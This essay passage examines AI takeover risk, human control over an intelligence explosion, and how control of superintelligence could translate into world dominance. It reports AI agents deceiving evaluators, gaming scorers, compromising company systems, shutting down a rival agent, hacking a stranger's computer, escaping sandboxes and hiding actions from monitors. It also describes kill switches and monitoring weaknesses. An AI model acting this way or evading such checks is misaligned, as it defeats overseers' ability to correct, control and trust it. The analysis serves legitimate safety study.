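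OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed the questions with the investigators. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the main model. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the study period ended on July 13. The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did during one week, but weaker evidence about inherited goals, because the agents were taking tests and not training a successor.

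### A low risk that may not last

Anthropic's published assessments of its own models have become less reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In controlled tests intended to bring out dangerous tendencies, Claude Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent when several agents competed in a shared workspace.

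Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The reason a model gets a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If the model is safe because its goals are good, its successors may inherit some of that safety. If it is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the rating stops applying when a more capable model arrives, and an intelligence explosion would produce more capable models very quickly. So even if a low rating justifies calm about one company's current models, it may not justify calm about the process that is building their successors.

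### Christiano's case for even odds

In the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave the most prominent recent argument that people will lose control. He helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person fighting the US military. He sees a high risk of this within three years. He would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

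He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect development to take the fastest possible path, but he still considers the chance exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He calls any number a subjective opinion because he has no quantitative model and knows of no class of similar events from which to calculate a probability.

Part of his argument is that AI is improving quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. He also believes AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning resembles mathematics, although it is messier and its experiments need more computing power.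 Within two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, though he has low confidence in the data.

The other part concerns motive. Training produces systems that seek high scores, and penalties can teach them to conceal their cheating. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* summarises the argument that a system may then come to treat the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. Nobody has yet shown that current methods for controlling advanced systems, such as having weaker models supervise stronger ones, will work. Christiano doubts that companies and governments assess risk well enough to notice in time that something is going wrong.

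His published estimates do not follow a simple trend. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quoted him as giving a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead, and up to about a 50% chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. His 50% estimate in November assumes the fastest possible development, which the September figures do not, so the difference does not show that his three-year estimate rose.

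### What others infer from the same incidents

Some specialists hold views close to Christiano's. Kokotajlo thinks that humans are more likely than not to lose control under current race conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10%, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The AI researcher and author Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. Hubinger and Marcus are discussing extinction, though, while Christiano's definition of a takeover includes futures in which people survive without power, so someone could agree with Marcus and still expect humans to lose control.

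There are good reasons for a lower estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence: that a failure begins, that it spreads, and that people fail to interrupt it and cannot recover afterwards. Chan and colleagues add that AI could also speed up safety research, and might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it surpasses them in general, which would leave more time to respond.

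By that standard, the Hugging Face incident supports only the early steps. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they wanted to deceive people. Activity also fell sharply because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the central coordinators, and because the attack had produced little that helped trick the scorer. OpenAI describes the behaviour as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests, and says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged it as unsafe. On this reading, better isolation and monitoring would fix much of the problem.

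Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course that an attempted takeover would, but that they lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't see humans as obstacles. Cotra judges that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. That percentage is an impression, and it depends on how hard the remaining steps are, which can't be determined from the incident. The agents did little to hide from human investigators, but Cotra thinks they easily could have if they had focused on it.

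The same disagreement arises over four incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes one from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried and failed eight times to quit, then broke into a stranger's computer that it took to be part of the exercise. In only 1% of its blocks of reasoning did it consider that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. Anthropic told Congress that misconfigured tests, not misaligned goals, best explained such incidents, but later retreated from that statement.

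A bad test setup can explain how a model reached the internet, but not why it did so little to check whose computer it was attacking. Anthropic replies that many of these behaviours have changed considerably as its training has evolved. If so, correction between generations is working, and the more hopeful rows of the table apply. But a model can also appear to improve by hiding more of what it does, so Anthropic's own tests can't settle whether the behaviour has improved. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

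## Whether humans could keep control, and by what means

If a developer can't tell from its tests whether a model has improved, it needs some other basis for letting the model work on its successor. The developer could use AI it already trusts to check the next system. It could pause at capability levels chosen in advance until its checks catch up. Or it could hand the research to AI and keep only the largest decisions for people. The developer could combine all three, but each depends on different things going right.

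### Trusting each generation to check the next

If people can align one system about as capable as they are, it can help them align a slightly more capable one, which can help with the next. Each generation then only has to understand the one that follows it, so nobody has to judge a superintelligence unaided.

Carl Shulman, who has studied intelligence explosions for more than a decade, gave reasons for relative optimism about keeping control in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that the AI that starts an explosion doesn't have to be far more capable than people, so for a time AI should be able to do a great deal of safety research but not yet be able to defeat its developers. Developers would then have advantages that no employer has over staff. They could put copies of a system into staged situations that seem to offer a chance to rebel, examine its internal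 activity as it decides, and retrain it if it fails. They could also reward one system for exposing another's deception. Shulman still considers an AI takeover a serious risk.

The first system has to be trustworthy, and good behaviour in tests may not show that it is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI must turn down a chance to seize power the first time it really has one, and nobody can safely test whether it will by giving it a real chance. Shulman's staged situations are a substitute, but they are much less useful if the system can tell they are staged.

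The checkers also have to fail in different ways. Suppose each of three AI checkers misses a fifth of dangerous faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the faults. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss the same 20%. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem, because the model they used to read the agents' records had taken part in the attack.

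Finally, safety research has to keep up. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment in years but not in months. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, the nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with about 40 at today's pace. If AI sped up alignment research by the same amount, people would do more than three years' worth in those 17 months, which might be enough by Kokotajlo's estimate. If alignment research stayed at today's pace because it had to wait for human understanding, they would do only 17 months' worth, and only about three of those months would fall during the last four doublings, when the systems change fastest.

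Much therefore depends on how much alignment research AI can do before anyone has good reason to trust it. AI can safely contribute a mathematical proof, because a computer can check each step whatever the AI's motives. It is harder to use an untrusted system's advice on whether its successor is honest.

### Stopping at set levels of capability

People can stop AI development before a dangerous system exists, even if they don't understand how that system would work. But they need a measurement that warns them early enough, someone willing to order the stop, a way to enforce it, and a standard for deciding when to resume. They also need their competitors not to overtake them in the meantime.

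OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders who decide whether to stop are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

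They have nonetheless stopped twice. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some development for two weeks after judging that an unreleased model called Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause over safety. The threshold may have triggered the pause late, because Fortune had reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own limits.

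The next pause, from September 20 to October 1, is a better test because it followed a failure to stop. A research model had found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were then confused about whether it should have stopped, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to shut the run down by hand.

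OpenAI halted certain training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models. It also had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training after an 11-day pause. It said it had found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

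Outside evidence is less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

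### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitoring system or a researcher has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, and if Control Room breaks down, every request fails. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

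The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, so they exclude the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, the problem was noticed, but deciding and acting took hours. Control Room fixes the mechanical part of that delay but can't make a hesitant reviewer decide, although clear rules about who may stop a job would help. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system.

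Even a short delay in stopping AI systems would matter more in an intelligence explosion. If a company were using the 20 million researcher-equivalents that Chan and colleagues estimate, and they took 35 seconds to stop after being ordered to, they would do about 8,000 days' worth of research in that time. If they took two and a half hours, they would do about two million days' worth.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that one company's leaders will interrupt valuable work when they see a concrete problem, and that they can now do so quickly. It is weak evidence about whether people could control far more capable systems. OpenAI noticed the September breach, but a more capable system might hide one. Control Room can only refuse requests that pass through it, so if a model copied itself to a computer elsewhere, the switch would not affect the copy. AI agents that write and maintain the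 company's software might also be able to alter the switch.

OpenAI's September pause does not show whether rivals would stop too. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has said that its pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. In the worked example, a developer that pauses for 11 days loses about 8% of a doubling at the start of the explosion but about 70% of one by the ninth doubling, so pausing would set it back further as the need to pause grew.

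### A shared limit

OpenAI calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. The limits would apply to everyone and could rise as safeguards improve and people's own capabilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model.

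The proposed yardstick is perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity takes little computing power to measure and is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the test text. But a developer can make a model much better at long tasks by training it further or giving it better tools, without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would miss those gains, which could be a large part of a software explosion.

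The proposal also depends on rivals agreeing to it and on someone checking that they comply. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI called on other leading developers to join it in committing never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. Such a commitment is useful only if developers can tell when they are about to break it.

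### Handing over the research

People might instead decide that an AI system is trustworthy enough to run the research by itself. It would design its successors, run the experiments and judge the results, while humans would decide only the most important matters, such as whether to build a much more capable system or put AI in charge of weapons. This is the only one of the three approaches that lets research go as fast as the AI can do it, so a company racing its competitors would find it attractive.

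The system would need good motives as well as good judgement about which decisions are important. A change in how it trains its successor might look like a technical detail but matter more than anything on the board's agenda. The system would also write the briefings, choose the options and predict the consequences, so people might approve nearly everything, as they do for Agent-5 in *AI 2027*.

This may or may not still be control. Patients who agree to surgery don't understand most of what the surgeon will do, but they can refuse, ask another surgeon, and expect the first one to accept their answer, so they control the decision that matters to them. By contrast, the British monarch must approve every Act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and other people control what becomes law.

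People who hand AI research over to AI systems keep the kind of control a patient has over a doctor's treatment, as long as they can get independent advice, refuse what the systems propose and cope with the consequences of refusing. They lose that control if every adviser is a copy of the same system, or if their economy and army would collapse without it. Few of them could check the goals of new systems, so the arrangement would work only while their trust was justified, and they might be unable to take the research back.

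### Aguirre's case that superintelligence would absorb power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thinks no such arrangement would last on the present path. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence would absorb its owners' power instead of adding to it. In his view, the first group to build one would not control it for long, if at all, so a race to build it is self-defeating.

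Aguirre sets five requirements for meaningful human control. OpenAI's experience this autumn bears on some of them:

| Requirement | What people must be able to do | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the system is doing and why | Monitors caught the September breach, but more capable models have become harder to monitor |
| Goal modification | Change what the system is trying to achieve | None, because a halt leaves the model's goals as they were |
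| Behavioural boundaries | Set limits that the system keeps to | A model got past its internet restrictions |
| Decision override | Reverse a particular choice | Little, because staff stopped a whole run |
| Emergency shutdown | Stop the system quickly | About 2.5 hours in September, and 35 seconds by design since November |

Comprehensibility is the most debatable requirement. Laurynas Adomaitis of the Swedish research institute RISE argues that control can't mean access to every detail of what AI systems are doing, and that people need "signals good enough to act on". A surgical patient has such signals, but can rely on surgeons' training and earlier patients' experience. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

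Aguirre gives three reasons why people could not meet the requirements. Control is inherently adversarial, and people would lose to a faster and more strategic opponent. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to control meaningfully. Competition also pushes companies and governments to weaken their controls.

### Does control have to be adversarial?

The claim about conflict holds only if the system has something to gain by escaping control. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a misaligned system would have a reason to take power away from people, because they would probably use that power to disable or correct it. This explanation depends on misalignment, since a system that wants people to be able to correct it loses nothing it cares about when they do.

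Some aligned systems might still resist human control. Suppose that people give an AI the goal of protecting public health, and officials then order it to end a programme that it correctly believes will save a million lives. It has a reason to resist, even though everybody approves of its goal. If it also has the goal of accepting legitimate correction, it will object and then comply. Whether control of an aligned system is adversarial therefore depends on what developers align it to. Aligning it with good outcomes isn't enough to prevent resistance, but a system that defers to its controllers will also defer when they are wrong.

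Developers who can't tell whether their system is an opponent must design their controls as if it were. Banks audit honest cashiers for the same reason, and although the audits cost money, an honest cashier doesn't try to defeat them. Aguirre's argument is a good reason to build controls that could withstand an opponent, but its conclusion that people would lose holds only if the system really is one.

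A misaligned system might also have reasons not to fight. Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that a rational system would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. That should restrain the weaker systems early in an explosion, though it might only make them wait. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that misaligned AI is more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate them. The argument relies on how agents behave when each has power over the other, and an intelligence explosion could end that balance within months. People would also not control these AI systems even if the systems left them in peace.

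Another reply is that humans may not face a single opponent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the picture of superintelligence as one mind with one goal, and describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services. People could then keep control by assigning each service a limited task. The Hugging Face attack makes this less reassuring, because separate agents organised themselves against OpenAI's intentions.

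### Directing something more capable than yourself

Aguirre's argument about speed and complexity would still apply even if alignment worked perfectly. He illustrates it with a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. During her eight-hour day, the company gets through fifty working days. If it needs one decision from her on each of those days, she has less than ten minutes for each. If it needs only one a month, she has more than three hours, which is enough for a serious decision. But if the company ran a hundred times faster still, she would have two minutes for each monthly decision.

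Human organisations are the best evidence that people can control something more capable than themselves. An aircraft manufacturer can do things that none of its members could do or fully understand, yet its directors can still cancel an aircraft. The newsletter Understanding AI predicts that AI will make more and more tactical decisions while people such as generals keep the strategic ones. It adds that people often discover what they want only when they see a concrete proposal, as when a chief executive sees a factory blueprint and realises that she left something out of her instructions.

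One of its readers objected that AI might eventually give better feedback than the executive. It may well, but that alone wouldn't end her control, since executives already overrule people who know more than they do. A more serious difficulty is that an executive relies on people about as capable as her staff to help her control the company. Auditors, rival managers and courts can all uncover what employees hide, and she can replace an employee with someone equally good. If copies of one AI system do all the work, she has no equally capable alternative to check or replace them. The comparison with organisations therefore holds only as far as independent AI systems are available to check the others, which brings back the problem of trusting each generation to check the next.

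She could also make the company wait for her. An aligned AI would wait if she asked it to, so the difference in speed matters most when waiting would put her at too great a disadvantage. That makes competition the most important of Aguirre's premises. In *Keep the Future Human*, an earlier essay, Aguirre asks what happens to warfare when generals must constantly defer to AI to avoid giving the enemy a decisive advantage. Even if those generals all had reliable off switches, they might never dare to use them.

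Unlike the claims about conflict and speed, the claim about competition describes how companies and governments behave now, and they could behave differently, for example under an internationally agreed slowdown. Aguirre accepts that people might get a controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems, whose properties are mathematically proven, and expanding their capability gradually, but he thinks this would require developers to reverse almost all their current priorities. His case is strong against a fast race to build systems that nobody can check, but much weaker against a slow approach that stops while people can still check them.

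### How to tell real control from nominal control

Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who formally have control but can't exercise it have lost it. *Who May Command* (2026), from GARP, an association of risk managers, lists ways this can happen with a human in the loop. The person may not understand the plan, may get more requests than anyone could examine, may be unable to act at machine speed, or may get the choice only after the action has begun.

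Approval records alone can't show whether a committee is really overseeing an AI system. If it approves all 400 of the system's requests, the requests may have been excellent or the committee may have stopped reading them. Outsiders could test this by secretly adding ten requests with serious faults. If the members catch at least half of such faults on average, and catch or miss each independently, the chance that they would miss all ten is less than one in a thousand. A committee that approved all ten would therefore almost certainly have only nominal control. Catching the planted faults would be weaker evidence of real control, because a capable system could hide its own faults better than the testers hid theirs, or could recognise the planted requests and warn the committee to look carefully.

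A more informative test would be for people to reject something the AI strongly recommends, for reasons they worked out without its help, and accept a real loss. An outside group would then have to confirm that the system's work, and the goals of its successor, had changed to match. OpenAI's pause meets part of this standard, since the company stopped valuable work and accepted the loss. But it was not overruling an AI's advice, and it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. A system might also accept many refusals and resist only one that threatened its plans. People would therefore have to start testing their control before they depended on the systems too much to refuse, and keep testing it as the systems became more capable.

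## How control of superintelligence could become control of the world

People who can overrule, correct and redirect a superintelligence can also use it against other people. How much power that gives them over the rest of the world depends on how quickly they can turn better research into weapons, factories, territory and political support, and how soon others can do the same.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

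Writers on this question mostly use two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (Bostrom 2014, quoted in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025). Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all be singletons.

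An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it to form a singleton, and countries could form a singleton by treaty without any of them having such an advantage. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually form a singleton, but he gives no date. An agency with a large lead in AI could form one by using that lead to stop others from catching up. If surveillance then let the agency suppress every internal challenge, its rule might never end.

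This section tests the claim that whoever controls an intelligence explosion could dominate the world within years. They might do it through military force, industrial growth, the capture of unclaimed resources, or political influence.

### Military and cyber superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as militarily decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

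The comparison only works if military technology advances fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They calculate that this would require research effort to grow about 10,000-fold over the decade, after allowing for delays from experiments and equipment, and they conservatively forecast ten-million-fold growth. At ten times the normal pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two or three years, which fits the upper part of Aschenbrenner's range. He also thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive, but for a four-month lead to be worth 20 to 30 years, military technology would have to advance 60 to 90 times as fast as normal.

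Whoever controlled a superintelligence would also have to build the weapons it designed. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit into a large aircraft hangar, but billions of drones would have to be manufactured and delivered to their targets. Cyberattacks avoid this problem, and Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive relies partly on hacking that could shut down militaries with older technology. But computers can be repaired, so an attacker that disabled an army this way would need forces of its own, or a credible threat, to make the other side obey for long.

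Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Aschenbrenner expected that superintelligence could overcome them too, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. The attacker would need almost perfect results without being able to rehearse on the real target. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the chance of stopping each one is 99.9%, the chance of stopping them all rises to about 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance that at least one gets through.

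Sam Winter-Levy told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion or even the risk of war. But in the conventional view of theorists such as Thomas Schelling, deterrence makes the outcome of a contest depend less on who has the stronger forces and more on how much each side will risk. The slowest part of the military route is therefore probably building enough weapons, and gaining enough confidence in them, to attack a nuclear power. That power might act before the attacker was ready.

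### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration of physical production in which AI and robots build more factories, robots and chips. Today, a manufacturer that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers. If AI and robots could replace almost all skilled labour, this limit would disappear, and factories could build more factories, doubling their number many times.

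MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast automated industry could grow. New power plants and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of these factories made copies while the rest made other goods, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of a person paid $50,000 a year does $250,000 worth of work annually. Even with running costs of $25,000 a year, it pays for itself in less than six months.

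To indicate how fast growth might eventually become, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in under a week. This shows that something complicated can copy itself that quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast an economy that needs mines, steel mills and chip factories could grow.

The early doublings will probably be the slowest step, because people have to build the first capable robots, and today's general-purpose robots are very clumsy. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally they make products with atomic precision.

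Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI but win the industrial race. It might reinvest more of its output or ignore environmental rules. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Whoever controls the best AI would therefore not automatically control the fastest-growing industry.

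### Davidson's case for outgrowing the world

Davidson asks whether the leading country could use this kind of growth to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. But if a country can spend its output on AI and robots, the added labour produces more output, and the country's growth rate can rise, which economists call superexponential growth. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate, so the largest country eventually produces more than 99% of world output.

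That model leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, so if the United States went alone with its 25% of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's can. That ratio is 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

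No country is self-sufficient, either. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country that started with more than half of the total would still have more than half and could outgrow the rest. It could also reduce trade gradually, or use the threat of ending it to negotiate terms that keep it ahead. If output doubled every year or faster, the lost output might be small compared with what the country stood to gain.

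Members of a bloc might also hesitate because some of them could be left behind later. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could reassure the members, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He has no such answer to diffusion, the spread of a capability by imitation, trade, publication or theft. Others can copy technology that the leader has to invent. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a graph of how its performance rose with computing power helped others build similar systems. Trade would spread physical technology too, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI might instruct workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots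 in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, coordinated closely and tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could attempt the same.

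An appendix considers a single company. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it almost all the world's cognitive labour. It would then have to gain more physical capital than everyone else, who have about $400 trillion worth, before a rival caught up. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

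$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson would bet against this right after human-level AI, when he expects physical capital to double about once a year. At that rate, growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion would take more than eight years. He later added that the company would have much better AI after a software intelligence explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible. A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that help its rivals, but its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

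Paul Christiano was more sceptical in Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book. He noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give a team with a billion-dollar budget only a modest fraction of world output. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to steal theirs.

### A country with a one-year lead

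An idealised example shows how fast growth would have to become. Suppose that a country's output at time t is proportional to

(T − t)^(−1/ε)

Here T is the moment at which the formula gives infinite output, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so Davidson's simplest model is the case ε = 1. A second country follows the same curve one year later, and the two don't trade or copy each other. When the leader is τ (tau) years from T, the follower is τ + 1 years from the equivalent point, so the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

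((τ + 1) ÷ τ)^(1/ε)

The leader produces 99% of their joint output when this factor is 99. With ε = 1, that happens less than four days before T, when the leader's output is doubling about every 3 days. With ε = 0.5, it happens 41 days before T, when the leader's output is doubling about every 14 days.

| Leader's share of joint output | Growth needed in one year | Doubling time on reaching that share, ε = 1 | Doubling time on reaching that share, ε = 0.5 | Steady doubling time with the same result |
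|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3-fold | 127 days | 173 days | 230 days |
| 90% | 9-fold | 32 days | 63 days | 115 days |
| 99% | 99-fold | 3 days | 14 days | 55 days |

The last column follows from the fact that the follower's output always equals what the leader's was a year earlier. Whatever the growth curve, the leader can be 99 times as large as the follower only if its output has grown 99-fold in a year, or 6.6 doublings. If output instead doubled once a year, as Davidson expects soon after human-level AI, the leader would hold a steady two-thirds of the total.

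The required doubling time is proportional to the lead. With a ten-year lead, the leader reaches 99% if its output doubles every 26 days (ε = 1) or 141 days (ε = 0.5). With a four-month lead, the figures are about one day and five days.

Davidson gives a much less demanding figure: output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce the vast majority of it. The difference comes mainly from the length of the lead. On his curve, an economy that doubles every 30 years and has twice the output of another is about 43 years ahead. If it already doubles every year, the same ratio is a lead of less than a year and a half. A larger economy therefore has a big advantage if growth accelerates gradually from today's rate, but a much smaller advantage if AI quickly raises growth everywhere.

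If the leader's output started by doubling once a year and followed the formula, it would reach 99% after 1.4 years with ε = 1 and after 2.8 years with ε = 0.5. The formula therefore implies domination within years, but physical production probably can't follow the curve that far. Ord's point about generation times applies even more to industry than to software, since an economy whose factories take ten months to build could hardly double every three days. Growth alone would make one country dominant only if it became extraordinarily fast, the lead was much longer than a year, or the leader could prevent others from copying it.

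### How quickly others catch up

AI capabilities have so far spread within months. The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Mozilla later put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

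The lag is longer for some abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, and estimated that it was four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking.

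Governments and companies can lengthen the lag. For Chinese models, it could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder for others to use their models' outputs as training data. These measures are a small-scale version of the blocked diffusion that Davidson describes, and so far they would add months to the lag.

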